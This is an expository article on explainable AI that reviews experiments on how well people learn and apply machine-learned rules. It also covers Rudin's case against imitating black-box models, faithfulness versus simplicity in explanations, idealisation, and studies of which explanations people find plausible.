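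The choice of similarity measure can affect the result. A standard geometric comparison treats all of the network's internal features alike, including those irrelevant to the task. Parisini and colleagues count only differences that affect the prediction, and give most weight to cases where the network is undecided. They simulated a treasure hunt 50 times on a round Earth, where depth shortens both distances, and 50 times on a flat one, where it affects neither. Their score was significantly higher on the round Earth (p = 0.0054), while the standard comparison showed no significant difference between the two (p = 0.118).

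They also detected frustration in networks trained on real text and images. When they added the missing concept to a readable model, the relations among its existing concepts changed and fitted the network's features better. They already had a name for the concept they added, but in a new application the method would point to an unnamed feature, and somebody would still have to work out that it meant depth.

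## Cognitive limits: how much of a rule people can learn and apply

Even when a layer's words mean the same thing to its readers as to the network, the readers still have to take in its rules and use them on new cases. Ai and colleagues measure how much a machine's rules help people do this with a quantity they call the explanatory effect. For a given concept and group of people, it is

explanatory effect = (accuracy after studying the machine's explanation) − (accuracy after studying the examples alone)

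The effect of an explanation is people's average accuracy with it minus their average accuracy without it, measured on new cases after a brief period of study. If people score 70 per cent with the explanation and 60 per cent without it, the effect is 10 percentage points. A positive effect means that the explanation is beneficial and the system meets Michie's ultra-strong criterion. The explanation is harmful if the effect is negative.

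The effect of explaining a rule is the difference between results with and without the explanation, so it depends on how hard the rule is to find without help. If everyone can work out the rule from examples, the effect is close to zero, however well people understand the explanation. To show a large effect, researchers need a rule that people can follow once it is explained but are unlikely to discover on their own.

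### A rule that people could apply but not find

In 2018, Muggleton and colleagues made such a rule by disguising the definition of a grandparent as invented chemistry. They called the relation "exothermic" and replaced "father" and "mother" with two kinds of link. A learning program called Metagol found the four rules that cover the possible combinations. The participants were 43 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück with a good background in logic and in Prolog, the programming language the rules were written in.

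Twenty-two of the 43 participants first saw only the observations and a few test results, and tried to work out the rule. Thirteen wrote down an answer, and one was correct. Without that student, the group averaged 1.76 correct answers to seven questions about new cases. After seeing Metagol's rules, the same students averaged 5.24. The other 21 participants did an unrelated task first, then saw the rules and averaged 4.33.

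The best estimate of the explanation's effect is the difference between the two groups, which is 4.33 minus 1.76, or 2.57 questions (about 37 percentage points). The first group's own improvement was larger, but these students had already practised on a similar test, and the gap between 5.24 and 4.33 could be due to chance.

An effect this large is hard to dismiss, but the unaided score is oddly low. Five of the seven questions were yes-or-no, so someone who guessed on those five would average 2.5 correct. Nine of the 22 students hadn't written down any rule. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from students who had given up rather than settled on a wrong rule. The students could also read Prolog, which most users of a decision layer can't.

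### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues asked when an explanation harms rather than helps. They answered with the cognitive window, which turns Michie's human window into two limits that can be calculated, one on the size of the rules people have to learn and the other on the work of applying them.

To measure size, they assume that people learn roughly as their program does, by searching through the rules that might fit the examples. The program makes each clause (a single rule in a logic program) by filling in a template, or metarule. Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, give this one:

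`P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B).`

Putting "grandparent" in place of P, and "parent" in place of both Q and R, produces the rule for grandparents.

Suppose there are m templates, p predicates to put in them, and at most j conditions in each clause. A clause then has 1 + j places to fill, one for its conclusion and j for its conditions, so it can take m × p^(1+j) forms. For a program of n clauses, the number of possibilities is

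m^n × p^((1+j)n)

Ai and colleagues studied tic-tac-toe with four templates, two predicates and at most two conditions, so each clause can take 4 × 2³ = 32 forms.

| Clauses in the program | Possible programs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 7 | 34,359,738,368 |

They conjecture that every group of people has a largest number of clauses that all its members can understand, and that explanations with more clauses than that do harm. People who can't learn the whole program learn only part of it, and make mistakes because the strategy they follow is incomplete. The clause count is a rough measure because it leaves out invented predicates.

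Ai and colleagues measure the work of applying a program by scoring the symbols in every statement the program goes through to reach an answer. A variable gets one point, and a constant gets one point per character. A statement gets one point for its predicate plus the points for everything inside it, and a final "true" or "false" gets one point.

In their example, the top row of the board is X, X, O, the middle row has only an X in the centre, and the bottom row is O, blank, O. The program writes the board as the letter b followed by nine marks, which costs 10. It then looks for a legal move:

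| Statement | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The question: which board S can follow this one? | 1 + 10 + 1 | 12 |
| The answer: this board, followed by the board with an X at bottom centre | 1 + 10 + 10 | 21 |
| "True" | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 34 |

A total of 34 means little by itself, so Ai and colleagues compare the cost of the explained rules with that of the simplest solution, the program that uses the fewest starting concepts. If the explained rules cost at least as much to apply, the conjecture predicts no benefit. The costs aren't based on data about people, and a player who sees the board as a single picture may not have to handle it as ten symbols.

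### How "number of pairs" saves work

The simplest program for noughts and crosses starts with only two concepts, a legal move and a won board. To win in two moves, it has to find a move after which the opponent can't win at once and every reply still leaves a winning move. Suppose X holds the top-left and bottom-left corners, and O holds the top-middle and middle-left squares. X then takes the bottom-right corner. Four squares are empty, so O has four replies and X has three moves after each, giving 12 continuations to think through.

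Ai and colleagues gave their program, MIPlain, one more concept, the number of pairs a player has. A pair is two of the player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. MIPlain then learned that X can win in two moves by reaching a position where X has exactly two pairs and O has none. For example, if X has one pair along the bottom row and another on a diagonal, O can block only one of them. A player can apply this rule by checking the board's eight lines for pairs, without imagining any replies.

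Pairs save no work when X can win in one move, because both programs look for the winning move. They do save work for wins in three moves, but the full rule is seven clauses long. X has to make exactly one pair, have no pair left after O replies, and then have a two-move win available.

### The Island Game

Ai and colleagues first tested MIPlain's explanations on ordinary noughts and crosses, in three trials with undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They found no consistent effect in any trial. They thought the adults already knew the game too well and the pupils had too much to take in.

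They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, which has three islands with three territories each. Every territory has one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning combinations match the lines in noughts and crosses exactly, but the game doesn't show the familiar grid.

All participants learned the rules and what a pair is, then chose the best move in 15 positions, five for each length of win. In training, they chose between two moves in nine more positions and found out which was right. Half of them also received explanations. In an example from Ai and colleagues, the explanation for the right move is that the player now has two pairs, in water and fish, and the opponent has none. Everyone then answered 15 more questions without explanations.

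Of 90 Mechanical Turk workers, Ai and colleagues analysed the 58 whose initial scores were close to the average, 29 in each group.

| Length of win | Clauses in the rule | Result with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One move | 1 | No significant difference |
| Two moves | 2 | Better (p = 0.028) |
| Three moves | 7 | Worse (p = 0.005) |

Both groups knew about pairs, so the benefit on two-move wins came from explaining how to use them. The harm on three-move wins is more surprising, because the explanations were correct. Perhaps players remembered only fragments of them. The two rules would be easy to mix up, because the three-move rule begins by making exactly one pair and the two-move rule requires exactly two.

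Both results are somewhat uncertain. Ai and colleagues describe the three-move result in one place as a fall in the group's own performance, and in another as worse performance than that of people who learned unaided. Only the second is a negative explanatory effect. They also tested three lengths of win, and a standard correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, which the harm would still meet but the benefit would not.

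The evidence for where the limit lies is weaker. Ai and colleagues asked some participants to describe their strategies in writing, and inferred from the descriptions that Mechanical Turk workers could manage rules of up to two clauses and a group of students could manage up to four. They then used these limits to explain the harm in the same experiment. Any limit from two to six clauses would have explained it equally well, because they tested no rules with three to six clauses. The three-move rule also requires players to plan further ahead, so its length may not have caused the harm.

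The student limit is based on 13 people, nine with explanations and four without. The comparison of scores included only seven of the nine and two of the four, and it showed no significant effect. If the limits were right, they would be strict. Designers of an earlier program for chess endings allowed seven clauses per definition, give or take two, following the psychologist George Miller's estimate of short-term memory.

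The limit on how much work a rule can take to apply has even less support. It predicts that explanations won't help with one-move wins, and Ai and colleagues counted the lack of a significant benefit as confirmation. But a trial with 29 people in each group can easily miss a real benefit, and only a clear improvement would have counted against the prediction.

### Concepts that a program invents

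In the Island Game, the researchers supplied the concept of a pair. Some learning programs can invent intermediate concepts themselves, which is known as predicate invention. In an example from Cropper and colleagues, a program has to remove the first four items from a list. Its template allows only two conditions per clause, so it invents a predicate that removes two items and uses it twice. Invented predicates make programs shorter, and so easier to learn from few examples. But an invented predicate has a name like "inv1", and the reader has to work out what it means.

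Muggleton and colleagues tested whether invented concepts help people too. They gave 78 Osnabrück students a family tree and logic programs for four relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. The program for great-grandparent needs eight rules if it uses only "father" and "mother", but three with an invented concept that amounts to "parent". The students answered seven questions about each relation and tried to identify it.

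The invented concept didn't help in general. The strongest evidence of a benefit was only marginal (p = 0.09), and it came from the great-grandparent relation when all the predicates had meaningless names and the students answered the questions before trying to name the relation.

Recognising the relation mattered more. The 32 students who correctly named it "ancestor" averaged 5.75 out of seven on the questions about it, while the 39 who gave a wrong name averaged 3.08. Students who understood the program would also find it easier to name, so this doesn't show that having a name produces understanding. Asking students for a name before the questions did not improve their answers.

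The same experiment is evidence against any limit based only on the number of clauses. Across all the students, the average score works out at about 6.2 for great-grandparent and 4.2 for ancestor, although the ancestor program has only four rules. Ancestor is difficult because its definition refers to itself: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of someone who is an ancestor of Y. Ancestor also came last, when the students may have been tired but had the most practice.

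Designers can also shorten an explanation by removing or clustering irrelevant details. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) investigates both methods.

### When the rules stay in view

Players of the Island Game had to remember what they had learned, but someone reading a decision layer's explanation usually has the rules on the screen. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studied this situation with rules about aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. A rule might state which foods suit a calm alien, or one that is nodding in sunny weather. In a second version, the rules matched symptoms with medicines.

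In three tasks, participants predicted what the system would recommend, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and judged whether that answer would change if one fact about the alien were different. Lage and colleagues varied the length of the rules, how often conditions recurred, and the number of intermediate concepts. They either gave each concept a name and a line of its own, or wrote it out in full wherever the rules used it.

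In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) expected that naming a group of conditions would save readers time, because a name might let them hold one idea in mind instead of several conditions. This reasoning goes back to Miller, and they illustrate it with the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people for six experiments. They removed those who failed the practice questions and a few who took very long to answer a question, which left 367. The table shows how much extra time correct answers took.

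| Change to the rules | Foods: extra seconds | Medicines: extra seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more intermediate concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Adding one concept increased readers' time about as much as adding five or six lines. Repetition had no statistically significant effect, although designers of rule sets have worked hard to reduce overlap between rules. Lage and colleagues suggest that designers pay more attention to length and to how they introduce new concepts.

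Naming the concepts slowed people down, contrary to expectation. Lage and colleagues think the extra lines may have made the rules harder to scan, since a reader had to find the definition and then the line that used it. When the concept was written out instead, a reader could get the answer from one long line.

This seems to conflict with the value of pairs in noughts and crosses, but the concepts were used differently. Players of the Island Game learned what a pair was at the start and could use it throughout, instead of searching through possible replies. In the alien experiments, each question was about a new alien, and a named concept appeared only twice in the rules. A new concept is probably worth learning if people will use it many times, but for a single decision it may be quicker to read the conditions in full. The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this.

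None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, even though some rule sets had ten lines. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so the difficulty probably showed up as extra time. They had also excluded people who couldn't do the practice questions. Still, ten lines were not too many for people who could look back at them. The supposed limits of two and four clauses concern rules that people have to remember, so designers shouldn't use them as a maximum for rules on a screen.

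The type of question mattered more than most changes to the rules. People took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to judge the effect of a changed fact than to predict a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. A birdwatcher makes the same kind of judgment when working out whether correcting "striped chest" would change the identification.

### Teaching the parts first

People who can't learn a long rule all at once may be able to learn it in stages. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, using the sorting method merge sort. Merging combines two ordered lists into one by repeatedly comparing the next item from each and taking the smaller. Merge sort starts with single items and merges them into longer and longer lists until only one list is left.

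In the experiment, participants arranged pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance scale on the screen to compare two at a time. Some practised merging before sorting, and others practised sorting first. Within each order, half received explanations of merging based on rules that a version of Metagol had learned. Of 124 Mechanical Turk workers, the analysis covered 79 who scored close to average on a test of abstract reasoning, about 20 in each of the four groups.

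Ai and colleagues predicted that learning to merge first would shrink the search for a way to sort. A program that already has merging can define sorting in three clauses with eight predicates, while one that doesn't needs five clauses with six predicates. They compare 3 × ln 8 (about 6.2) with 5 × ln 6 (about 9.0), which are the logarithms of 8³ = 512 and 6⁵ = 7,776 possibilities.

People who learned merging first sorted better in the final test (p = 0.001). But they had just practised sorting, while the others had worked on merging between their sorting practice and the test. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that people may remember recent material better, and the design can't separate this from the benefit of learning the parts first.

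The explanations had no significant effect on scores for either merging or sorting. Ai and colleagues had predicted no benefit for merging because the explained rules took as much effort to apply as the simplest solution. They again counted a null result as confirmation.

The explanations of merging may have affected how people sorted. Ai and colleagues compared the order in which participants weighed the fruit with the steps of 24 sorting programs. Among people who had learned merging first without explanations, the number who used something like merge sort at least once rose from two of 20 in practice to nine in the test. Among those given explanations, merge sort remained rare, but the number using something like quicksort, which divides the items around a chosen one, rose from seven of 20 to 13. In that group, attempts that resembled quicksort also scored higher than other attempts (p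 = 0.043). But Ai and colleagues examined several strategies in each group and reported those with the clearest changes. Also, between a fifth and just over a third of each group's test attempts matched none of the 24 programs.

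## Simplicity against faithfulness: what is lost when detail is left out

People can take in only so much at once, so designers often leave detail out of explanations. But a shorter explanation may no longer match the system it describes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that nobody should take this risk in decisions such as those about parole or medical treatment. She argues that a simple model should make the decision itself rather than explain a complicated model that does.

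### Why a simpler copy has to differ

Rudin objects to imitating layers. The argument runs as follows:

1. An imitating layer is useful only if it is simpler than the network it copies.
2. If a simpler model gave the same answer as the network in every case, people could use it in place of the network.
3. People keep the network because they have no simple model that does the same job, so the imitating layer must give a different answer somewhere.
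4. In those cases the explanation is wrong, and the reader doesn't know which cases they are.
5. The reader therefore can't trust the explanation, or the network behind it.

Some complicated networks do simple things. A huge network might have learned nothing more than the two-condition rule for Savannah sparrows, and a short rule could then copy it perfectly. The network would be unnecessary, so Rudin would keep the rule and throw the network away. If the rule doesn't copy the network exactly, it misleads somebody about what the network does.

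This dilemma applies to a single simple model that covers every case, but an explanation of one decision can be both short and exact. For example, the abductive explanations that Paul and colleagues computed each list a few features whose values guarantee the network's decision, whatever the other features are. A collection of such explanations covering every possible input could still be far too long to replace the network.

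Rudin's argument is weaker when it moves from a wrong explanation to an untrustworthy network. Rudin reasons that a copy that agrees with the network 90 per cent of the time is wrong one time in ten, so nobody can rely on it. But people rely on medical tests with known error rates, and they can trust a network because of its record on past cases, however bad its explanations are. The argument is stronger when someone has to justify a single decision. An average of 90 per cent doesn't help a prisoner who has been refused parole if the explanation of their own case is wrong.

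A copy can also mislead people when its answers are right. Most American programs that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a fairly accurate copy could contain the rule that a person will be arrested because they are black. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program used in American courts, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. To avoid this confusion, Rudin suggests calling such copies "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

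Rudin's alternative is attractive only if simple models predict well enough. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information about a person, yet Rudin reports that three rules based on age and the number of past crimes are equally accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1 per cent. Both tasks use tables of meaningful facts, but in Koh and colleagues' experiments with photographs of birds, the readable layers reduced accuracy somewhat. A designer may therefore have to choose between a less accurate model and an inexact explanation.

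### Whether the difference matters

Rudin's argument shows that a simpler copy of a network must differ from it somewhere, but the difference may affect only cases that nobody will ever need explained. Suppose a rule gives the same answer as a city's network for every steel or concrete bridge and goes wrong only for rope bridges. If the city has no rope bridges, its inspectors lose nothing by relying on the rule.

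Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, build this idea into their definition of a good explanation. In simplified form, they look for the explanation E of a model M with

the smallest L(E), provided that d(M, E) ≤ ε

Here L(E) is the length of the explanation in bits, d measures the gap between what the model does and what someone could reconstruct from the explanation, and ε is the largest gap the reader will accept. The reader can choose to measure d only on inputs that occur naturally or that matter for the task. Gauderis and colleagues apply the limit to each part of the model that the explanation covers as well as to the final answer, so a reconstruction that reached the right answers by using race instead of age would fail.

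L(E) is hard to measure because it depends on what the reader already knows. Gauderis and colleagues therefore substitute a quantity that a computer can calculate from the model's structure.

Their approach also requires someone to decide in advance which cases matter. When the inspectors in the earlier example switched from yellow paint to blue, the city came to depend on a kind of photograph nobody had tested. The disagreements may also be concentrated among unusual cases, where people most want an explanation. Kodavanti and colleagues' breast cancer rules, for example, disagreed with the network on many patients with extreme values.

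### How much detail a faithful description needs

Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, searched for the least detailed description that was still faithful. They started with formulas that a program had fitted to data, a technique called symbolic regression. A language model, Llama 3 8B, described each formula in words, and a second copy of the language model tried to write down the formula from the description. The description passed if

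max |g(x) − f(x)| ≤ 0.02σ

where f is the original formula, g is the reconstructed one, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity being predicted. Mayrhuber and colleagues checked this at 200 points. The test is stricter than an average, because a single large error is enough to fail it.

The first description of each formula covered only the overall trend. If it failed, the next one named each term and whether it raised or lowered the result. Further attempts added the relative sizes of the effects, then curves and interactions, and finally a full mathematical account of every term.

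Of 250 runs on five datasets, 84 per cent produced a description that passed. In 57 per cent of runs, the description needed at most the terms and their directions, and in 70 per cent it needed at most their relative sizes as well. The success rate ranged from 62 per cent on a dataset with a difficult interaction to 100 per cent on one whose formula was one variable multiplied by another.

Longer formulas tended to need more detailed descriptions, but the correlation was only 0.28, so length accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation. On four of the five datasets, the level of detail varied more between repeated attempts to describe the same formula than between different formulas, so the result depended heavily on how well the language models did on a particular attempt.

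The descriptions that passed may also have contained more detail than their level suggests. Unless a formula is very simple, nobody could reconstruct it this precisely from knowing only which terms raise the result and which lower it. Many of these descriptions must have included numbers, or else the second language model got the numbers some other way. When its first attempt failed, that model received a second prompt with information about the size of its error. Mayrhuber and colleagues leave the question of whether the short descriptions are useful to people for future work.

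A description can be faithful to a formula that fits the data poorly. On one dataset, 90 per cent of the runs produced a faithful description, although the formulas explained only 12 to 30 per cent of the variation in the data.

Formulas are an easy case because anyone can calculate both the original and the reconstruction and compare the results. The AI company Anthropic has trained its model Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, but a translation can be readable without being accurate.

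### Useful falsehoods

Another reply to Rudin is that an explanation can be false and still help people understand. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that a model built to imitate a network calculates its answers differently and sometimes gets different answers, but points out that scientific models have both faults too and people still learn a great deal from them.

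Fleisher's main example is the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT

which relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to the amount of gas n and its temperature T, with R as a constant. The law treats the molecules as if they had no effect on one another, which is false. At low pressure and high temperature, however, these effects hardly change the result. Leaving them out makes the law easier to use and also tells the reader that they don't matter under those conditions. Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood of this kind an idealisation.

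Some idealisations leave out things that matter. Vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with regurgitated blood, and biologists have explained this with a model in which favours benefit the giver over repeated encounters. The model assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually, so it leaves out chance and sexual reproduction. Both affect how real bats evolve, but including them would make it harder to see how sharing benefits the giver.

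Fleisher argues that LIME, a popular method for explaining single decisions, works in a similar way. To explain why a network refused a loan, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, with, say, a different income or debt, and records the network's decision on each. It then fits a weighted sum to these decisions, giving the most importance to the copies closest to the original, and reports the features with the largest weights. The network doesn't calculate a weighted sum, and a feature that LIME leaves out might matter if it changed a lot. But the explanation may be enough for an applicant who only wants to know which small changes would help.

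In one demonstration, LIME used an inexact copy of a network to show that the network was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. This finding was true and important, which is enough to refute the claim that such copies can never provide understanding. Fleisher sets out to refute only that claim, and concedes that LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features matter, that people can deliberately fool such methods, and that successful uses may be rare.

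Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks what separates a good idealisation from a deceptive one. The ideal gas law is false, but under the right conditions it only distorts things that make little difference to the answer. A model of nitrogen pollution from the Dutch health institute RIVM distorted something that affected the question people were using it to answer. It treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. This saved computation but put too much of the blame on farms, and the assumption was later dropped.

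Sullivan turns this into tests for explanations of networks. Let b be the network and e the explanation model. One test, called map, requires the two to agree on every input:

b(x) = e(x) for every x

The other, called elimination, looks at a single decision. Let X be all the features of the case and I the ones that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The network's decision must stay the same when someone removes any of the irrelevant ones:

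b(X − Y) = b(X) for every Y contained in I

The recidivism example shows why agreement isn't enough. A rule based on race might match the program's predictions closely, or even perfectly in a particular set of data, and so do well on map. But it would fail elimination, because it treats age and criminal history as irrelevant, and removing them from the input would change the program's predictions.

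Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP fall short on both tests. There is direct evidence on the map test, since in one comparison the best method of this type agreed with the network only about 85 per cent of the time. The evidence on the elimination test is weaker. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested it, and relied partly on research in which people deliberately built models so that LIME and SHAP would miss their most important feature. This shows that the methods can be manipulated, but not how often they fail on models that weren't built this way. Sufficiency measures come close to testing elimination directly, because they remove everything the explanation leaves out and check whether the model's answer stays the same.

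Even a good idealisation can mislead someone who doesn't know its limits. Physicists know that the gas law fails at high pressure and use a different equation there. But a loan applicant who reads a list of important features may not know that it applies only to small changes. The list could therefore mislead the applicant even if it helps an engineer, so Sullivan recommends asking readers what they think an explanation is for and where it stops applying.

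### Removing and clustering details in a logic program

With a logic program, it is possible to work out exactly which details can go and for which cases. Saribatur and colleagues do this in answer set programming, a type of logic programming in which a solver finds the collections of statements that satisfy all the rules. Their example is a program that decides whether a flower has a scent:

```
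needs_water :- grows_in_water.
needs_water :- grows_in_mud.
scent :- spiky_leaves, needs_water, head_larger_than_leaf.
```

A flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water, and has a head larger than its leaves. It needs water if it grows in water or mud.

Suppose the program will only ever deal with three flowers, all of which have spiky leaves. The condition about spiky leaves then never affects the outcome, so Saribatur and colleagues delete it, which they call removal. Growing in water and growing in mud both lead to the same conclusion, so they merge them into a single condition, which they call clustering. The result is

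```
needs_water :- grows_in_water_or_mud.
scent :- needs_water, head_larger_than_leaf.
```

To define when such a change is safe, let P be the program, F the facts about one case, and m the operation that removes or merges details. AS stands for the answer sets, the collections of statements that the solver finds. The change is safe for a list of cases if, for every F on the list,

m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F))

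In words, running the full program and then simplifying its answer has to give the same result as simplifying everything first and then running the program. The shortened flower program passes for the three flowers on the list, but it goes wrong when a fourth flower has smooth leaves:

| Flower | Leaves | Habitat | Head | Full program | Shortened program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spiky | Water | Larger than leaf | Scent | Scent |
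| 2 | Spiky | Mud | Smaller than leaf | No scent | No scent |
| 3 | Spiky | Sand | Larger than leaf | No scent | No scent |
| Not on the list | Smooth | Water | Larger than leaf | No scent | Scent |

Removal caused this mistake. Clustering is safe here for any flower, because water and mud have the same consequences everywhere in the program. It would stop being safe if someone added a rule that applied only to mud.

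The shortened program also fails Sullivan's elimination test. It treats spiky leaves as irrelevant, but without that fact in the first flower's description, the full program no longer concludes that the flower has a scent. A detail that is the same in every listed case can still be essential to the decision. An explanation of what would have to change for the flower to lose its scent should mention the leaves.

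A designer could avoid the problem by stating the shared condition once, for example with the heading "For flowers with spiky leaves". The individual explanations would stay short, and the reader would know when not to use them.

### What happened when people read the shortened explanations

Saribatur and colleagues tested both kinds of simplification in an online experiment about flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each type of plant, participants saw two examples that belonged to a category, such as slow-growing cacti, with an explanation of why each belonged. They then classified six new plants without explanations and rated their confidence.

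The paper reports 99 participants, but the group sizes add up to 97. Nineteen people received full explanations, 19 received clustered explanations, 15 received explanations with details removed, and 44 received clustered explanations with details removed. The table shows the significant differences between groups.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Answer time |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering against full explanations | Higher (p = 0.009) | None reported |
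| Removal against full explanations | None reported | None reported |
| Both changes against full explanations | Higher (p = 0.016) | Faster (p = 0.018) |
| Both changes against clustering | None reported | Faster (p = 0.017) |

Saribatur and colleagues conclude that clustering improves understanding and removal reduces effort. Their evidence on effort is that people who received both changes were faster than those who received only clustering. The study found no significant gain in speed from removal alone, but with a group of 15 it could easily have missed one.

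The accuracy results are fragile. The p-values appear to be uncorrected, and a standard correction for the six possible comparisons between four groups would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, which neither result meets. Of the 157 people who started the study, 54 didn't finish it. Saribatur and colleagues attribute the unequal group sizes to random assignment, but if more people dropped out of some groups than others, the remaining groups may not have been comparable.

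If clustering did help, it may have been because it added information, not because it left something out. The full explanation for a flower growing in water mentions only water, while the clustered explanation mentions "water or mud", which also tells the reader about a habitat this flower doesn't have. The extra information may have helped people who had to work out a rule from two examples.

The experiment by Saribatur and colleagues measured the benefits of removing detail but not the main risk, which is that the shortened rules can be wrong when a removed detail matters. The researchers decided which details were irrelevant by looking at all the plants in the experiment, including those in the test, so the shortened rules were exact for every test plant.

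The groups did not differ significantly in average confidence or in how useful they rated the explanations. People were more confident when they were right (80 out of 100 on average) than when they were wrong (69).

### Explanations that people find convincing

Those ratings measure how people feel about an explanation, which can differ from what they can do with it. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. For example, a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days is easy to apply, but people are unlikely to believe it.

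Designers often assume that shorter rules are more plausible. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this by showing people pairs of machine-learned rules, one longer than the other, and asking which was more plausible. In one pair, the shorter rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, while the longer rule did so if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. The two rules in a pair usually covered a similar number of cases and were about equally accurate, but participants didn't know this.

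The table shows how strongly a rule's length was related to its plausibility, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that people's preference for the longer rule always grew with the difference in length. The last column comes from a second group, who had to pass a quiz on the meaning of "and".

| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgments in first group | Relation to length | Relation after quiz on "and" |
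|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | Not reported |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | Not reported |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

People preferred longer rules for cities and mushrooms and had no clear preference for the other two subjects. The mushroom result comes from only ten pairs of rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues also counted every judgment separately, even when several came from the same person or concerned the same pair, so the result is probably less certain than it appears from their statistics.

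People may have preferred longer rules about cities because they misread "and". In a rule, "and" means that every condition has to hold, but inviting "friends and colleagues" to a party doesn't mean inviting only people who are both. When the quiz included questions about the meaning of "and", the share of people who failed it rose from 11 to 31 per cent for cities and from 13 to 44 per cent for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but persisted for mushrooms.

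Fürnkranz and colleagues compare the preference for longer rules to a known error in reasoning. When Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda, 85 per cent of people judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But preferring a longer rule isn't necessarily a mistake. Adding a condition makes a rule cover fewer cases, but it can make the rule more reliable for those cases. The longer mushroom rules may also have given people a fuller picture of the mushroom. In an older study that Fürnkranz and colleagues cite, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules because they were too short, and preferred explanations that gave a weight to every attribute.

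When Fürnkranz and colleagues added statistics to the rules about films, people preferred rules with a higher percentage of correct predictions but ignored how many films the percentage was based on. In one pair, one rule was right for 52 per cent of 995 films and the other for 53 per cent of 55 films. A difference of one percentage point means very little when one of the percentages is based on only 55 films.

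A designer who picks explanations by asking people which they prefer could therefore end up with rules that take longer to read and rest on less evidence. An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when users write in one language and staff read the explanations in English. For example, a bank customer might report in Hindi that money has left an account but not arrived. A model might summarize this in English as a failed transaction, which sounds reasonable but omits that the money is missing.

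Banerjee and colleagues had two language models make decisions about texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The three tasks were judging whether one statement follows from another, checking facts, and detecting hate speech, which gave 24 combinations of task, language and model. The models also had to quote the words they had relied on and write an explanation, either in the language of the text or in English.

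When the explanation was in English, hiding the quoted words changed the model's answer less often in all 24 combinations, so those words were less necessary to the decision. The largest drop was in checking facts in Hindi, where the share of answers that changed fell from 58 to 10 per cent. Yet in 16 of the 24 combinations, the words quoted in the English explanations overlapped more with the evidence people chose. In a separate check, people tended to find explanations more convincing when this overlap was greater, with a correlation of 0.67.

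Overlap was as likely to fall as to rise in the hate speech task. In one Chinese example, the model quoted a slur when it explained its decision in Chinese but left it out when it explained in English. Hiding the words quoted for the English explanation did not change the decision.

These results don't prove that the models chose worse evidence when writing in English. In all 24 combinations, the models were also more likely to give the same answer when they could see only the quoted words. If asking for English made their answers less sensitive to missing text, both changes would occur whichever words the models quoted. Hiding the same number of random words would help tell the two explanations apart.

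Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, argue that for some explanations, being plausible in context should take priority over describing the algorithm in full. A nurse who is told to change a patient's medication may get little from a list of scores such as age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08 and kidney function +0.15. Meske and colleagues want systems to explain why a recommendation makes medical sense, alongside or instead of how the program arrived at it. They based their proposal on existing research, interviews with and observation of six nursing staff, and interviews with six AI experts. This is reasonable evidence about what nurses want to know, but it doesn't show that such explanations would improve their decisions.

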